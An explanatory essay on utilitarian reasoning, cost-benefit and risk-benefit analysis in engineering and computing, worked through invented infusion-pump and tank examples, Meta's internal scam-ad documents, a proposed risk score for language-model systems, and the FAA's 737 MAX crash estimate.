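# Weighing harm and benefit in engineering and computing: utilitarian reasoning, cost-benefit analysis and risk-benefit analysis

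## Utilitarianism and the basic calculation

Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice is the one with the best total effect on the well-being of everyone affected, with each person counting equally. Its classic proponents are the English philosophers Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) and John Stuart Mill (1806–1873). Engineers, regulators and software companies apply a version of it when they decide whether a design is safe enough, whether to release a product, and how much to spend on preventing an accident. They mostly use two methods. Cost-benefit analysis compares options in monetary terms, and risk-benefit analysis weighs the chance and severity of harm against the expected benefit.

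Individual professionals usually first meet this subject as a conflict between duties. A programmer at a company that makes hospital equipment owes the employer loyal work, owes the hospital a product that does what the contract promised, and owes something to patients, who never signed a contract. The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* (1999), which a joint task force with the Association for Computing Machinery wrote for software engineers, puts these duties in a partial order: engineers should serve client and employer in ways "consistent with the public interest". Under one clause, they should "moderate" the interests of engineer, employer, client and users with the public good. The drafters did not specify how much moderation is enough, and wrote in the preamble that the code is "not a simple ethical algorithm". Utilitarianism gives a definite answer, which is to treat every party's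 gains and losses as the same kind of thing, add them up, and take the option with the highest total.

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), thought that most people rarely need to consider the public good. In ordinary life they can attend to the few people concerned. Only those whose actions affect "society in general", about one person in a thousand by Mill's estimate, need to think about the public good habitually. Someone whose code runs in ten thousand hospital machines belongs to this group.

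A looser form of the idea is common in engineering ethics. Guerrero, in *A Utilitarian Approach to Engineering*, a 2018 article for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, advises designers to list their trade-offs, such as a cheaper part that may be less safe or a popular feature that makes the product more dangerous, and to weigh the harms and benefits for everyone affected. This is sensible, but it gives little help when there are many harms and many benefits. The full theory does help in such cases, but it requires four commitments that many people reject.

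### The four parts of the theory

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an introductory online textbook, gives the parts their usual names: consequentialism, welfarism, impartiality and aggregationism.

Consequentialism is the claim that only the value of the outcome ultimately matters. On this view, breaking a promise is bad because of its consequences, so missing a delivery date is bad only to the extent that the delay harms the client or damages future trust. Deontologists, who hold that morality is a system of rules such as "do not lie", disagree. Consequentialism also implies that harm a company causes by acting weighs the same as equal harm it allows to continue, which matters a great deal in engineering. A patient's death from an old bug counts the same as a patient's death from a bad fix, though the two may feel different to the person who wrote the fix.

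Welfarism is the further claim that only well-being makes an outcome good or bad. Utilitarians disagree about what well-being is. Hedonists identify it with pleasant and unpleasant experience, desire theorists identify it with getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge. A morphine overdose is a harm on all three accounts. The accounts differ when, for example, a company reads its users' private messages and no user ever finds out or feels an effect. A hedonist would see no loss in this, while a desire theorist would see a loss for every user who wanted privacy. An analyst who leaves privacy out of the calculation has taken a side in this dispute, probably without noticing.

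Impartiality means that a given amount of well-being counts the same no matter whose it is. Mill required people to be "as strictly impartial as a disinterested and benevolent spectator" between their own happiness and that of others. The engineer's bonus and the employer's profit therefore count towards the total, with the same weight as everyone else's gains. The total depends on how much each person gains or loses, as well as on how many people do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* gives the example of a party where seven guests like chocolate ice cream and three like vanilla. Chocolate is the right order if everyone gets equal pleasure from their favourite, but if chocolate made the other three ill, vanilla could easily produce the larger total. Mill also included "the whole sentient creation", so far as possible, which brings in animals. Prioritarians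 object to weighting everyone's well-being equally, and give extra weight to the worst-off.

The calculation relies on aggregationism, the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in the lives it contains, so improving five lives is five times better than improving one life by the same amount. This implies that preventing enough mild headaches is better than saving a life, which many people find absurd. *Types of Utilitarianism* responds with the example of speed limits. Extremely low limits would save lives, yet most people think the inconvenience to all those drivers would be worse. People do make such trades, but a critic can reply that drivers bear the risk themselves in return for the time they save, whereas a person who dies so that others avoid headaches gains nothing. Software companies face a similar trade-off. If a safety warning takes two seconds to read and appears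 once to each of a hundred million users, it takes up a little over six years of human time, and someone has to decide whether preventing one injury is worth that.

The theory is also usually stated so that only the option with the highest total is right and every other option is wrong. Applied strictly, this gives odd results. *Types of Utilitarianism* describes Sophie, who can save nobody, 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or 1,000 at a still greater one. On the strict version, saving 999 is wrong, as is saving nobody. Leading utilitarians now more often treat rightness as a matter of degree. This suits engineering better, because how much better one release plan is than another usually matters more than which one ranks first.

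### Expected value, and judging acts or rules

Nobody knows a decision's outcome in advance, so utilitarians who want to guide decisions use expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here p is the probability of an outcome and v is its value. The outcomes must not overlap and must cover everything that can happen, so the probabilities add up to 1. *Types of Utilitarianism* compares a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150. The first has an expected value of 100 lives and the second of 75, so the first is the better choice, even though it will probably save no one.

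Judging a decision by its expected results can give the opposite verdict from judging it by its actual results. In another of the textbook's cases, a doctor treats a chronic runny nose with a drug that has a 1% chance of curing the patient and otherwise kills. The patient recovers, which is the best available outcome, but the decision was still reckless. Many philosophers think the question of which verdict is "really" correct is merely verbal, because both senses of "right" are useful. For professional decisions, the expected sense is the useful one because engineers are then judged on the evidence they had or should have had, even if a risky release happens to go well.

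The calculation described so far is act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own effects. Rule utilitarians judge an act by whether it conforms to the rules whose general adoption would have the best effects. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Brandt introduced the two names in the late 1950s, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) traces the rule-based view to George Berkeley in 1712. Suppose an engineer is thinking of skipping a required test because the product is almost certainly fine. An act utilitarian compares the effects of skipping and running the test this once, while a rule utilitarian compares a profession whose members always run the test with one whose members skip it whenever they feel sure. The two views differ less in practice than this example suggests, because act utilitarians also recommend rules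 of thumb for most decisions, given that case-by-case calculation is slow and error-prone.

### Cost-benefit and risk-benefit analysis

In cost-benefit analysis, the analyst compares options by expressing all their gains and losses in money and adding them up. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they plan significant public spending, recommends it for comparing options in detail. Officials estimate in pounds the main costs and benefits to society over a proposal's lifetime, adjust them for inflation and timing, and subtract the costs from the benefits.

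Cost-benefit analysis differs from utilitarianism first in its unit of measurement. A utilitarian adds up how much better or worse people's lives go, while a cost-benefit analyst adds up pounds, even though a pound generally does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

Cost-benefit analysis also leaves out some effects because they have no credible price. The UK government calls these effects, such as national security, "unmonetisable" and tells officials to report them in numbers or words beside the total. Its guidance also limits the analysis to UK residents and excludes visitors, with exceptions for cases such as foreign aid. Read literally, this rule excludes a tourist who dies of an overdose in a London hospital, whom a utilitarian would count like anyone else.

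Cost-benefit analysis can still be useful despite these objections, but its total is not a neutral finding, and the UK government does not let officials choose by the total alone. *Balancing Costs, Risks, Benefits, and Environmental Impacts* (2021), a chapter in an engineering ethics textbook, traces the method to utilitarian thinking and criticises the common belief that it is objective. The chapter recommends amending or supplementing the analysis where ethical objections apply, and replacing it with a comparison on several separate criteria only where that fails.

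Risk-benefit analysis compares the probability and severity of harm with the expected benefit, not necessarily in money. It is used mostly for medicines and medical devices. Leaving out money removes the distortion caused by differences in wealth, but it can also remove the common unit, so someone has to judge whether, for example, a given amount of pain relief justifies a given number of cases of liver damage. The comparison also often leaves out price, the manufacturer's costs and effects on people who never use the product. The test is usually whether one product's benefits exceed its risks, which is weaker than the utilitarian test of whether it does the most good of the available options. A drug pump that saves thousands of patients a year and kills one would pass the weaker test even if a free repair could save that one patient.

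### An invented example: the infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's body at a set rate, and its software can get the dose wrong. *Smiths Medical Recalls Medfusion 3500 and 4000 Syringe Pumps* describes an error that could deliver too much or too little of a drug, but only when staff interrupted an initial dose, primed the pump and then restarted the infusion. The manufacturer had received four complaints, including one serious injury and no deaths. *Smiths Medical Recalls Certain Medfusion 3500 and 4000 Syringe Infusion Pumps*, a US Food and Drug Administration notice about another recall of the same models, lists eight software issues, to which the manufacturer linked seven serious injuries and one death.

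In an invented example, a company has 10,000 pumps in hospitals, and each gives 1,000 infusions a year, for a total of ten million. A software fault causes one overdose per million infusions, or ten a year, and one overdose in ten is fatal. The expected toll is therefore one death a year until the fault is fixed.

The company's programmers have written a patch. They can ship it now or test it for six months first. If they ship it now, there is a 2% chance that it introduces a new fault that occurs ten times as often as the old one and that the company would catch after three months. Such a fault would cause 100 overdoses and 10 deaths in a year, or 2.5 deaths in the three months before it was caught.

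| Option | What happens | Probability | Deaths in that case | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship now | The patch works | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Ship now | The patch carries the new fault | 2% | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Test for six months | The old fault stays in the pumps | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shipping now results in 0.05 expected deaths and waiting results in 0.5, ten times as many. The chance of at least one death differs even more. If overdoses occur independently, that chance is about 39% with the delay and just under 2% without it.

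The 2% is a guess, so it helps to know how far off it could be before the decision changes. The break-even value is the value of an uncertain quantity at which two options come out equal; the UK government calls a closely related figure a "switching value". With p as the probability of a new fault, the two options tie when p × 2.5 = 0.5, which gives p = 20%. The programmers therefore only need to be confident that the true probability is below 20%.

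Deaths stand on both sides of this comparison, so nobody has to put a price on a life or trade one kind of harm for another. Most real decisions are harder for that reason alone. Even here the result rests on a good many assumptions:

- The patch removes the old fault even if it brings a new one, and every hospital installs it at once. After catching a new fault, the company also has a clean version ready. If hospitals had to return to the old software for the remaining three months, the cost of shipping now would rise to 0.055 expected deaths and the break-even probability would fall to about 18%.
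- Overdoses from the new fault are no deadlier than those from the old one. If every one of them were fatal, a bad patch would kill 25 people in three months, and at a 2% probability the two options would tie.
- The company notices the new fault within three months. This assumption has plenty of slack: at 2%, the fault would have to run for two and a half years before waiting came out level.
- Six months of testing finds any new fault. If it missed half of them, waiting would cost 0.525 expected deaths, so weak testing strengthens the case for shipping now.
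- Only deaths count. Non-fatal overdoses happen to point the same way, with 4.5 expected under the delay and 0.45 without it. The price of testing, the hours that hospital staff spend on installation and the loss of trust after a second fault are all missing.
- There are only two options. A warning to nurses during the six months, or a first release to a few hundred pumps, might beat both.
- The decision is a single act with no effect on later ones. A company that gets used to shipping untested patches may write worse patches, and then the 2% no longer holds. The IEEE Computer Society code has a rule on exactly this point: engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe and passes appropriate tests. An engineer who signs off the patch today has a ten-to-one advantage in expected deaths and, unless "appropriate" can mean a few days of testing while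 patients are at risk, a breach of the code.

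## Whose gains and losses are counted, and against which alternative

The pump company's programmers compared two options and counted deaths among patients. They could have gone wrong before doing any arithmetic, by leaving out an option or a group of people. An analysis therefore starts with three steps that often determine the result: listing the options, listing everyone they affect, and choosing a baseline, which is the situation the analyst compares each option with.

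### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose the same company is deciding whether to sell a new pump that causes one death per ten million infusions. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Deaths per ten million infusions | The new pump, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing: nurses set drips by hand | 20 | 19 fewer deaths |
| The company's old pump | 3 | 2 fewer deaths |
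| A rival's pump | 0.5 | 0.5 more deaths |

Marginal risk is the risk with a product minus the risk that would exist without it. The new pump is the same in every row, but its marginal risk is negative in the first two and positive in the last.

Changing the baseline cannot change the order of a complete list of options, because it subtracts the same number from each. When all four options are compared, the rival's pump ranks first whatever the baseline. The verdict depends on the baseline only when someone compares one product with a single alternative. Listing more options is the best protection against this, and it may also turn up a better one, such as finding out why the rival's pump is safer and copying it.

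If the company can only sell the pump or drop it, the right baseline is whatever hospitals would do without it. Suppose the old pump is out of production, so some hospitals would buy the rival's and the rest would set drips by hand. If s is the share of infusions that nurses would set by hand, the expected deaths without the new pump are 20s + 0.5(1 − s). This exceeds the new pump's expected deaths of 1 when s is above about 2.6%, in which case selling the pump saves lives even though a safer pump exists. AI developers rely on a similar argument when they compare a new model with rivals' models. The argument can be sound, but whoever makes it usually has an interest in making the alternative look bad.

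### The company's account and society's account

An analysis of a company's own gains and losses counts revenue, costs, fines and lawsuits, while an analysis for society as a whole counts the harm itself. A fine is a loss to the company and income to the government, so it cancels out in the analysis for society, but the injury that led to the fine does not.

Economists call the missing part an externality: a gain or loss that a decision brings to someone else, and for which the decision-maker neither pays nor gets paid. In symbols:

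Company's account = R − C − L

Society's account = V − C − H

R is what customers pay, V is what the product is worth to them, and C is the cost of making it. H is the harm, and L is what the company pays for that harm. On the harm side, the two accounts agree only if L equals H, that is, if the company pays for all the harm it causes. If L is smaller, some products that do more harm than good will still make a profit. On the benefit side, V is usually greater than R because customers get more from a product than they pay for it, so a company that paid for all the harm it caused would still turn down some products worth having.

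### The Meta documents

In November 2025 Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published figures from internal documents of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The article appears with several later ones in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Late in 2024, Meta staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal casinos, prohibited medical products and other banned goods. Each day Meta showed its users an estimated 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud, and these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

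Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, about as much as it earned in seven weeks from scam ads with "higher legal risk". A document from November 2024 compared the revenue from these ads, $3.5 billion every six months, with the likely cost of settlements, and concluded that the revenue was almost certainly larger.

This comparison is correct as a company's account, but it leaves out victims' losses. If those losses doubled while the fines stayed the same, neither figure would change. Even the Ford Pinto memo, a 1973 calculation about fuel-tank fires, counted deaths.

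In the first half of 2025, the Meta team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Revenue lost by blocking honest ads by mistake counted towards this limit. Even if the team had made no mistakes, it would have reached the limit after removing about 4% of the revenue from higher-risk scam ads.

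Meta also banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. Suspects below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests of this charge showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Charging for a harmful activity is a standard remedy for an externality, but in this case Meta, which sold the ads, kept the money.

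Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, but he did not give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, that acting only under regulatory pressure was not company policy, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. His objection to the 10% estimate weakens the $16 billion figure but not the comparison between fines and the $3.5 billion, which came from a narrower category.

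The fall in reports is harder to interpret, because reports fall both when there are fewer scams and when people stop reporting them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Those reports concerned messages, not ads, but users whose reports were ignored or rejected would have had little reason to file another.

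The 58% figure is also flattering because it compares Meta with its own recent past. Meta looks worse when compared with Google. Its staff concluded in April 2025 that scammers found it easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google's. Outsiders cannot check this properly because, as Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out, no platform publishes its share of scam ads. The article compares removals instead, citing 415 million scam ads at Google in 2024 and 134 million pieces of scam ad content at Meta in most of 2025. But a high number of removals can mean good policing or a lot of scams. Neither baseline shows what Meta should do next, which depends on the options it has.

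### The account a utilitarian would have drawn up

One of those options was to check the identity of every advertiser. According to a later article in the Pulitzer Prizes collection, Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion at 2024 levels. In Meta's own tests, scam ads fell by as much as 29% in places that required such checks. Meta decided against checking every advertiser unless lawmakers forced it to.

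A utilitarian would first list the people affected. They include people who lose money to scams, people whose names and faces scammers use, honest advertisers, and Meta's shareholders and staff. The list also includes the scammers and the workers whom crime rings force to run scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia.

The victims' losses are the largest item, but nobody knows how large. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), a data report from the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) attributes about $1.45 billion of this to Meta's three platforms. These figures include scams that didn't involve ads, but they leave out most victims, who never report their losses.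 Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*, cites an estimate by Meta's safety staff that its platforms were involved in a third of successful US scams, and links these scams to more than $50 billion in losses, about 35 times the reported figure for Meta's platforms.

Scammers' spending on ads gives another rough minimum for victims' losses, since they would not keep paying Meta $7 billion a year unless they expected to take more than that from their victims. The inference is loose because some of the ads may be honest and some scammers pay with other people's money. But an internal Meta analysis suggests that $7 billion is low. It found that rules making the company liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain alone could cost up to $9.3 billion.

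| Effect of checking every advertiser | Meta's account | Everyone's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the checks | −$2 billion | −$2 billion |
| Advertising that Meta no longer sells | Up to −$7.9 billion | Mostly cancels out, since advertisers keep the money |
| Fines avoided | Up to +$1 billion | Cancels out |
| Victims' losses avoided | Nothing | About +$2 billion (29% of $7 billion), probably more |
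| Honest ads that scam ads used to displace | Already in the second row | A gain of unknown size |
| Honest advertisers who fail or skip the check | Already in the second row | A loss of unknown size |

The checks would cost Meta up to $8.9 billion, but when everyone's gains and losses are counted, they roughly break even at the lowest plausible level of harm. The more victims' losses exceed that level, the stronger the case for the checks. The case is also stronger if the $2 billion is mostly a one-off cost, because the losses recur every year. But 29% was the best result in the tests, and a cut in scam ads may not reduce losses by the same proportion. If losses fell by only 10%, they would have to total $20 billion a year for the checks to break even.

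According to Santa Clara County Counsel's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), which opened the California county's lawsuit against Meta, scammers' bids raise auction prices for honest advertisers, and each scam ad that wins takes a space that a legitimate ad would have filled. The higher price moves money from advertisers to Meta, so Meta's gain offsets their loss. The displaced ad is a real loss, both to the business and to the customer who might have bought something genuine. Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, told Lazarus that scam ads also have a slower effect, because advertising works less well for everyone who pays for it when people stop trusting ads.

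The table leaves out what scammers lose when a scam fails. A strict utilitarian would have to include it, because a thief's well-being counts too. Theft then cancels out in money terms, as a fine does, but not in well-being. One former Canadian army officer lost C$40,000 to a scammer who had taken over a trusted colleague's Facebook account, and the loss probably hurt him more than the gain pleased the thief. The complaint also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 26% of people with lower incomes had lost money to an online scam or attack, compared with 15% of those with high incomes. Scams also involve fear, shame and forced labour, so they remain a large net harm. An analyst can exclude criminals' gains, as most people would want, but that is a moral judgement from outside utilitarianism.

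Meta's calculation changed in Taiwan when regulators put a price on the harm from scam ads. They threatened to fine the company $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Ads that broke Meta's rules brought in about $342 million a year in Taiwan, so 1,900 such fines would have equaled that revenue. Meta's staff calculated that disobeying would cost more than leaving the market, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers.

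Many of the blocked ads then ran in other countries, and according to a Meta document, "This would go for harm as well". An analysis that counted only a country's own residents, as the UK government's guidance generally requires, would count the whole reduction in Taiwan as a gain and leave out the new victims elsewhere. The 29% in the table is therefore based on the assumption that Meta verifies advertisers everywhere, which leaves scammers no unverified market on its platforms.

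### Victims who cannot claim

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a provisional finding that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor done enough to reduce it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Based on 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, the maximum would be about $12 billion, twelve times the largest fine in the Meta documents. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million ads in the past year, according to ABC News (*EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

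In the United States, Santa Clara County sued Meta over fraudulent advertisements in May 2026. Rhode Island became the first state to do so in October (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). The county wants Meta to repay victims and, according to a statement by one of its law firms, also seeks "treble remedies" (BLB&G, *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution*, 2026). Tripling makes sense when most victims never collect. If only one in three does, a company that pays triple pays for all the harm.

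Victims who sue for themselves have had less success, and losses that no court will award do not count among the company's costs, however large they are. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams on Facebook because federal securities law barred the state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. Meta has also invoked Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what others post, against a suit over ads that used real financial advisers' faces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*).

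The same gap can open inside a piece of software. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a score for systems built on language models, such as customer-service assistants. Engineers would use it to decide when a request deserves a stronger model or a human check. In simplified form:

RADE = U − λ(running costs + Σ pₖLₖ)

U is the value of correct answers per request. Running costs include computing, retries and human review. For each kind of failure k, p is its probability and L is the damage it causes. The factor λ converts costs into the units of U. If L includes only the operator's refunds, fines and legal exposure, a system can score well simply because the people it harms can be compensated cheaply or have no legal claim.

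In a hypothetical case, an assistant makes a mistake in one request per thousand, each mistake costs the customer $200, and one affected customer in twenty gets the money back from the operator. The operator's expected loss is 1 cent per request, while the total expected harm is 20 cents. A check that costs 5 cents per request and catches every mistake would therefore lose the operator money, even though it would prevent harm worth four times its cost. The operator would save money by adding the check only if more than a quarter of affected customers recovered their losses.

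Abbas and colleagues would include damage to everyone in L, counting payments between parties only to the extent that they reflect net damage. They also want outsiders to help set the numbers, since the operator gains from low ones. By default, they would exclude harm to people who did not accept the risk from the sum and instead cap its probability, both on average and for each affected group. This departs from utilitarianism because no amount of benefit can justify exceeding the cap.

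The paper is conceptual and tests none of this on a working system. It also doesn't say how high the ceiling should be, which is the main difficulty with scam ads, since a ceiling of zero would mean no ads. Meta's 0.15% ceiling limited how much revenue it could lose by fighting fraud, but there was no limit on the fraud itself.

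## Estimating how likely a harm is

After listing the options and the people they affect, an analyst needs to estimate the probability of each possible harm. For common harms, this mostly means counting past cases. If a delivery company's vans had 300 collisions in the last ten million miles, they will probably have about three per 100,000 miles next year too. The worst harms in engineering are usually too rare to estimate this way. If a machine has failed once in a million hours of use, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from one in 40 million hours to one in 180,000, a more than 200-fold difference.

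Engineers estimate how likely a rare accident is by breaking it into steps that happen often enough to measure. When nobody has data for a step, they ask experts for an estimate.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what can happen next. Each branch has a conditional probability, the probability of that step given everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the accident at its end. A fault tree works backward from the accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An engineer multiplies the probabilities of faults that must occur together. Where any one fault is enough, the engineer adds the probabilities if they are small.

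In an invented example, a chemical tank overflows if its inlet valve sticks open, the automatic cutoff fails and the operator does not respond to the alarm.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The valve sticks open | 1 in 10 per year | 0.1 per year |
| The cutoff fails, given the stuck valve | 1 in 100 | 0.001 per year |
| The operator does not respond, given both | 1 in 10 | 0.0001 per year |

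The result is one overflow in 10,000 years. Nobody could check that figure by watching tanks, and an error in any branch carries through to it. If an operator working alone at night with several alarms sounding fails half the time, the tank overflows five times as often.

A shared cause is harder to spot because every number the engineer measured can be right. Suppose a stuck level sensor causes half of the cutoff's failures, and the alarm depends on the same sensor, so it never sounds in those cases. The cutoff still fails one time in 100 and operators still miss one alarm in ten, but once the cutoff has failed, the chance that the operator does nothing is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The tank now overflows about once in 1,800 years. The engineer's mistake was to use the operator's average failure rate in the tree instead of the rate given that the cutoff has failed.

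Data are often scarcest for estimating how people will respond to a failure. Robert Jones, a former safety engineer at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described in The Columbian how he once had to estimate the chance that pilots would respond wrongly to a particular system failure. The FAA pilots he consulted gave him hugely different figures. He took an average, guided by 35 years of experience with flight controls, and used 1 in 100. Jones said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". The FAA used the same figure in a separate case, its analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX.

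### The 737 MAX after the first crash

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had wrongly shown that the nose was pointing too high, so flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose down. On 7 November, according to FlightGlobal, the FAA ordered airlines to inform pilots of the recovery procedure, in a directive that did not mention MCAS. On 3 December the FAA completed an estimate of how many more aircraft would crash if pilots had those instructions but the software was not changed.

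The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the main inputs to the FAA's estimate of crashes and deaths. The FAA expected a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a lifetime of 30 years. It assumed that 99 crews in 100 would react properly when MCAS activated by mistake, and that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. From these inputs, it estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, about 190 per crash.

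The FAA's rules call for at least a directive to airlines when the figure for a fleet is above 0.02 crashes, and 15.4 is 770 times that. The FAA also found that the risk was more than twice its guideline, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. But it had already issued a directive and expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so it let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing kept delivering new ones, and the fleet had grown to 387 by March. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in very similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

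In December, the FAA needed to know the chance of a crash before July, rather than the figure of 15 crashes over 30 years, because nobody planned to leave the software unchanged for that long. The FAA's own numbers allow a rough estimate. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, the fleet accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, and 15.4 crashes is one per 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for eight months add up to 267 aircraft-years. The table shows the resulting estimate and how it changes if more crews fail.

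| Crews that fail to cope | Crashes over the fleet's life, without a fix | Deaths over the fleet's life | Expected crashes in the eight months | Chance of at least one in the eight months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 2,921 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1 in 20 | 77 | 14,600 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 29,200 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 1 in 4 | 385 | 73,000 | 0.71 | 51% |

On the FAA's assumption, MCAS would activate by mistake about three times before the fix arrived, and all three crews would probably cope. If one crew in ten failed, keeping the MAX in the air meant a one-in-four chance of another crash. (The fleet's life is itself uncertain. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45 years, and if every aircraft flew that long, the 3% would fall to 2%.)

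The second crash was strong evidence against the figure of one crew in 100 failing. For a fleet of 387 aircraft, the FAA's estimate amounts to one crash every 24 years, and this one came after 14 weeks. The chance of a crash in those weeks was about 1% if one crew in 100 was failing, and over 20% if one in four was.

### Where the fault lay

The arithmetic was sound, but the assumption about crews was the main fault, and Boeing already had evidence against it. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the outcome as catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects a pilot to react to this kind of failure within four seconds. Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents but could not find any record of having told the FAA. One slow response cannot establish a failure rate, but it casts doubt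 on a rate of 1%, and House committee staff thought that the assumption "seems to be a gross over estimation".

The assumption also had the same weakness as the tank operator's branch. Pilots train for a runaway stabiliser, the general type of failure MCAS could cause, and most of them handle it. But the FAA needed the chance that they would handle it within about ten seconds and with many alarms sounding, the conditions described in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). A Boeing official told American Airlines pilots in November 2018 that the software and a trained pilot were "part of the system". If so, the pilot was the only backup for a single sensor, and nobody had measured how reliable that backup was.

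The FAA and Boeing have defended the decision. Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA in August 2019, said that the analysis was meant to help determine how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS, and, in Aerospace America (2019), that "immediate aggressive action was being taken". Boeing said that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's. An FAA representative added that such studies often overstate the danger, according to Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*. Using the analysis to set a deadline is reasonable, and a 3% chance of a crash might have been a defensible risk to take to keep the aircraft in service. Boeing's agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because an error in any assumption the two analyses shared would affect both.

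The FAA's use of the number was therefore the lesser fault. An FAA engineer could have replaced 1 in 100 with 1 in 10 in a few minutes and seen that the case for letting the plane keep flying depended almost entirely on a guess. It is also unclear whether the people in charge saw the result. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told committee staff, "I'm not familiar with the details of it", and the agency would not say which senior officials had known. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its tone is often prosecutorial, but the inputs and the result come from the FAA's own document.

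Congress then ordered an independent review of the method. The reviewers made 13 recommendations in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), although the FAA refused to discuss the MAX analysis with them. They found that the method had no proper way to assess how reliably crews would act in a given situation, and recommended collecting data on this. Engineers judged the effect of shared causes instead of calculating it. The handbook gave no guidance on uncertainty. Analysts chose when to test their assumptions and varied them one at a time, which misses the effect of several being wrong together. The FAA had only one recognised expert in the method. Its revised instructions, in *Order 8110.107B Chg 1*, address uncertainty in risk calculations and change the membership of the board that reviews them.

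A similar dispute arose after bird strikes on two MAX aircraft in 2023 set off an engine safety device that released oil into the air supply, filling a cabin and a cockpit with smoke. One FAA team wanted different takeoff procedures until Boeing and the engine maker had a permanent fix. The review board refused, saying that new procedures could add to pilots' workload and create other dangers. In April 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had followed its policy but that the board had not addressed all the concerns of the agency's accident investigators. According to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, these investigators thought the risk assessment "relied too heavily on human judgement". The FAA accepted the inspector general's recommendations and called the board "an effective tool". Both flights landed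 safely, and there had been no further cases by January 2026, so the board may have been right. But airlines will not finish installing the fix until mid-2028, a much longer wait than the eight months planned for MCAS.

### How much testing shows how much

With software, an obvious alternative to guessing is to run the program many times and count the failures. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

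(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To show that a pump causes fewer than one overdose per million infusions, its maker needs about three million infusions without an overdose. One overdose in those three million would raise the bound to 1.6 per million, and the maker would need about 4.7 million infusions in total, with no second overdose, to bring it back to one per million. The same rule determines how far driverless cars must travel to show that they rarely kill people.

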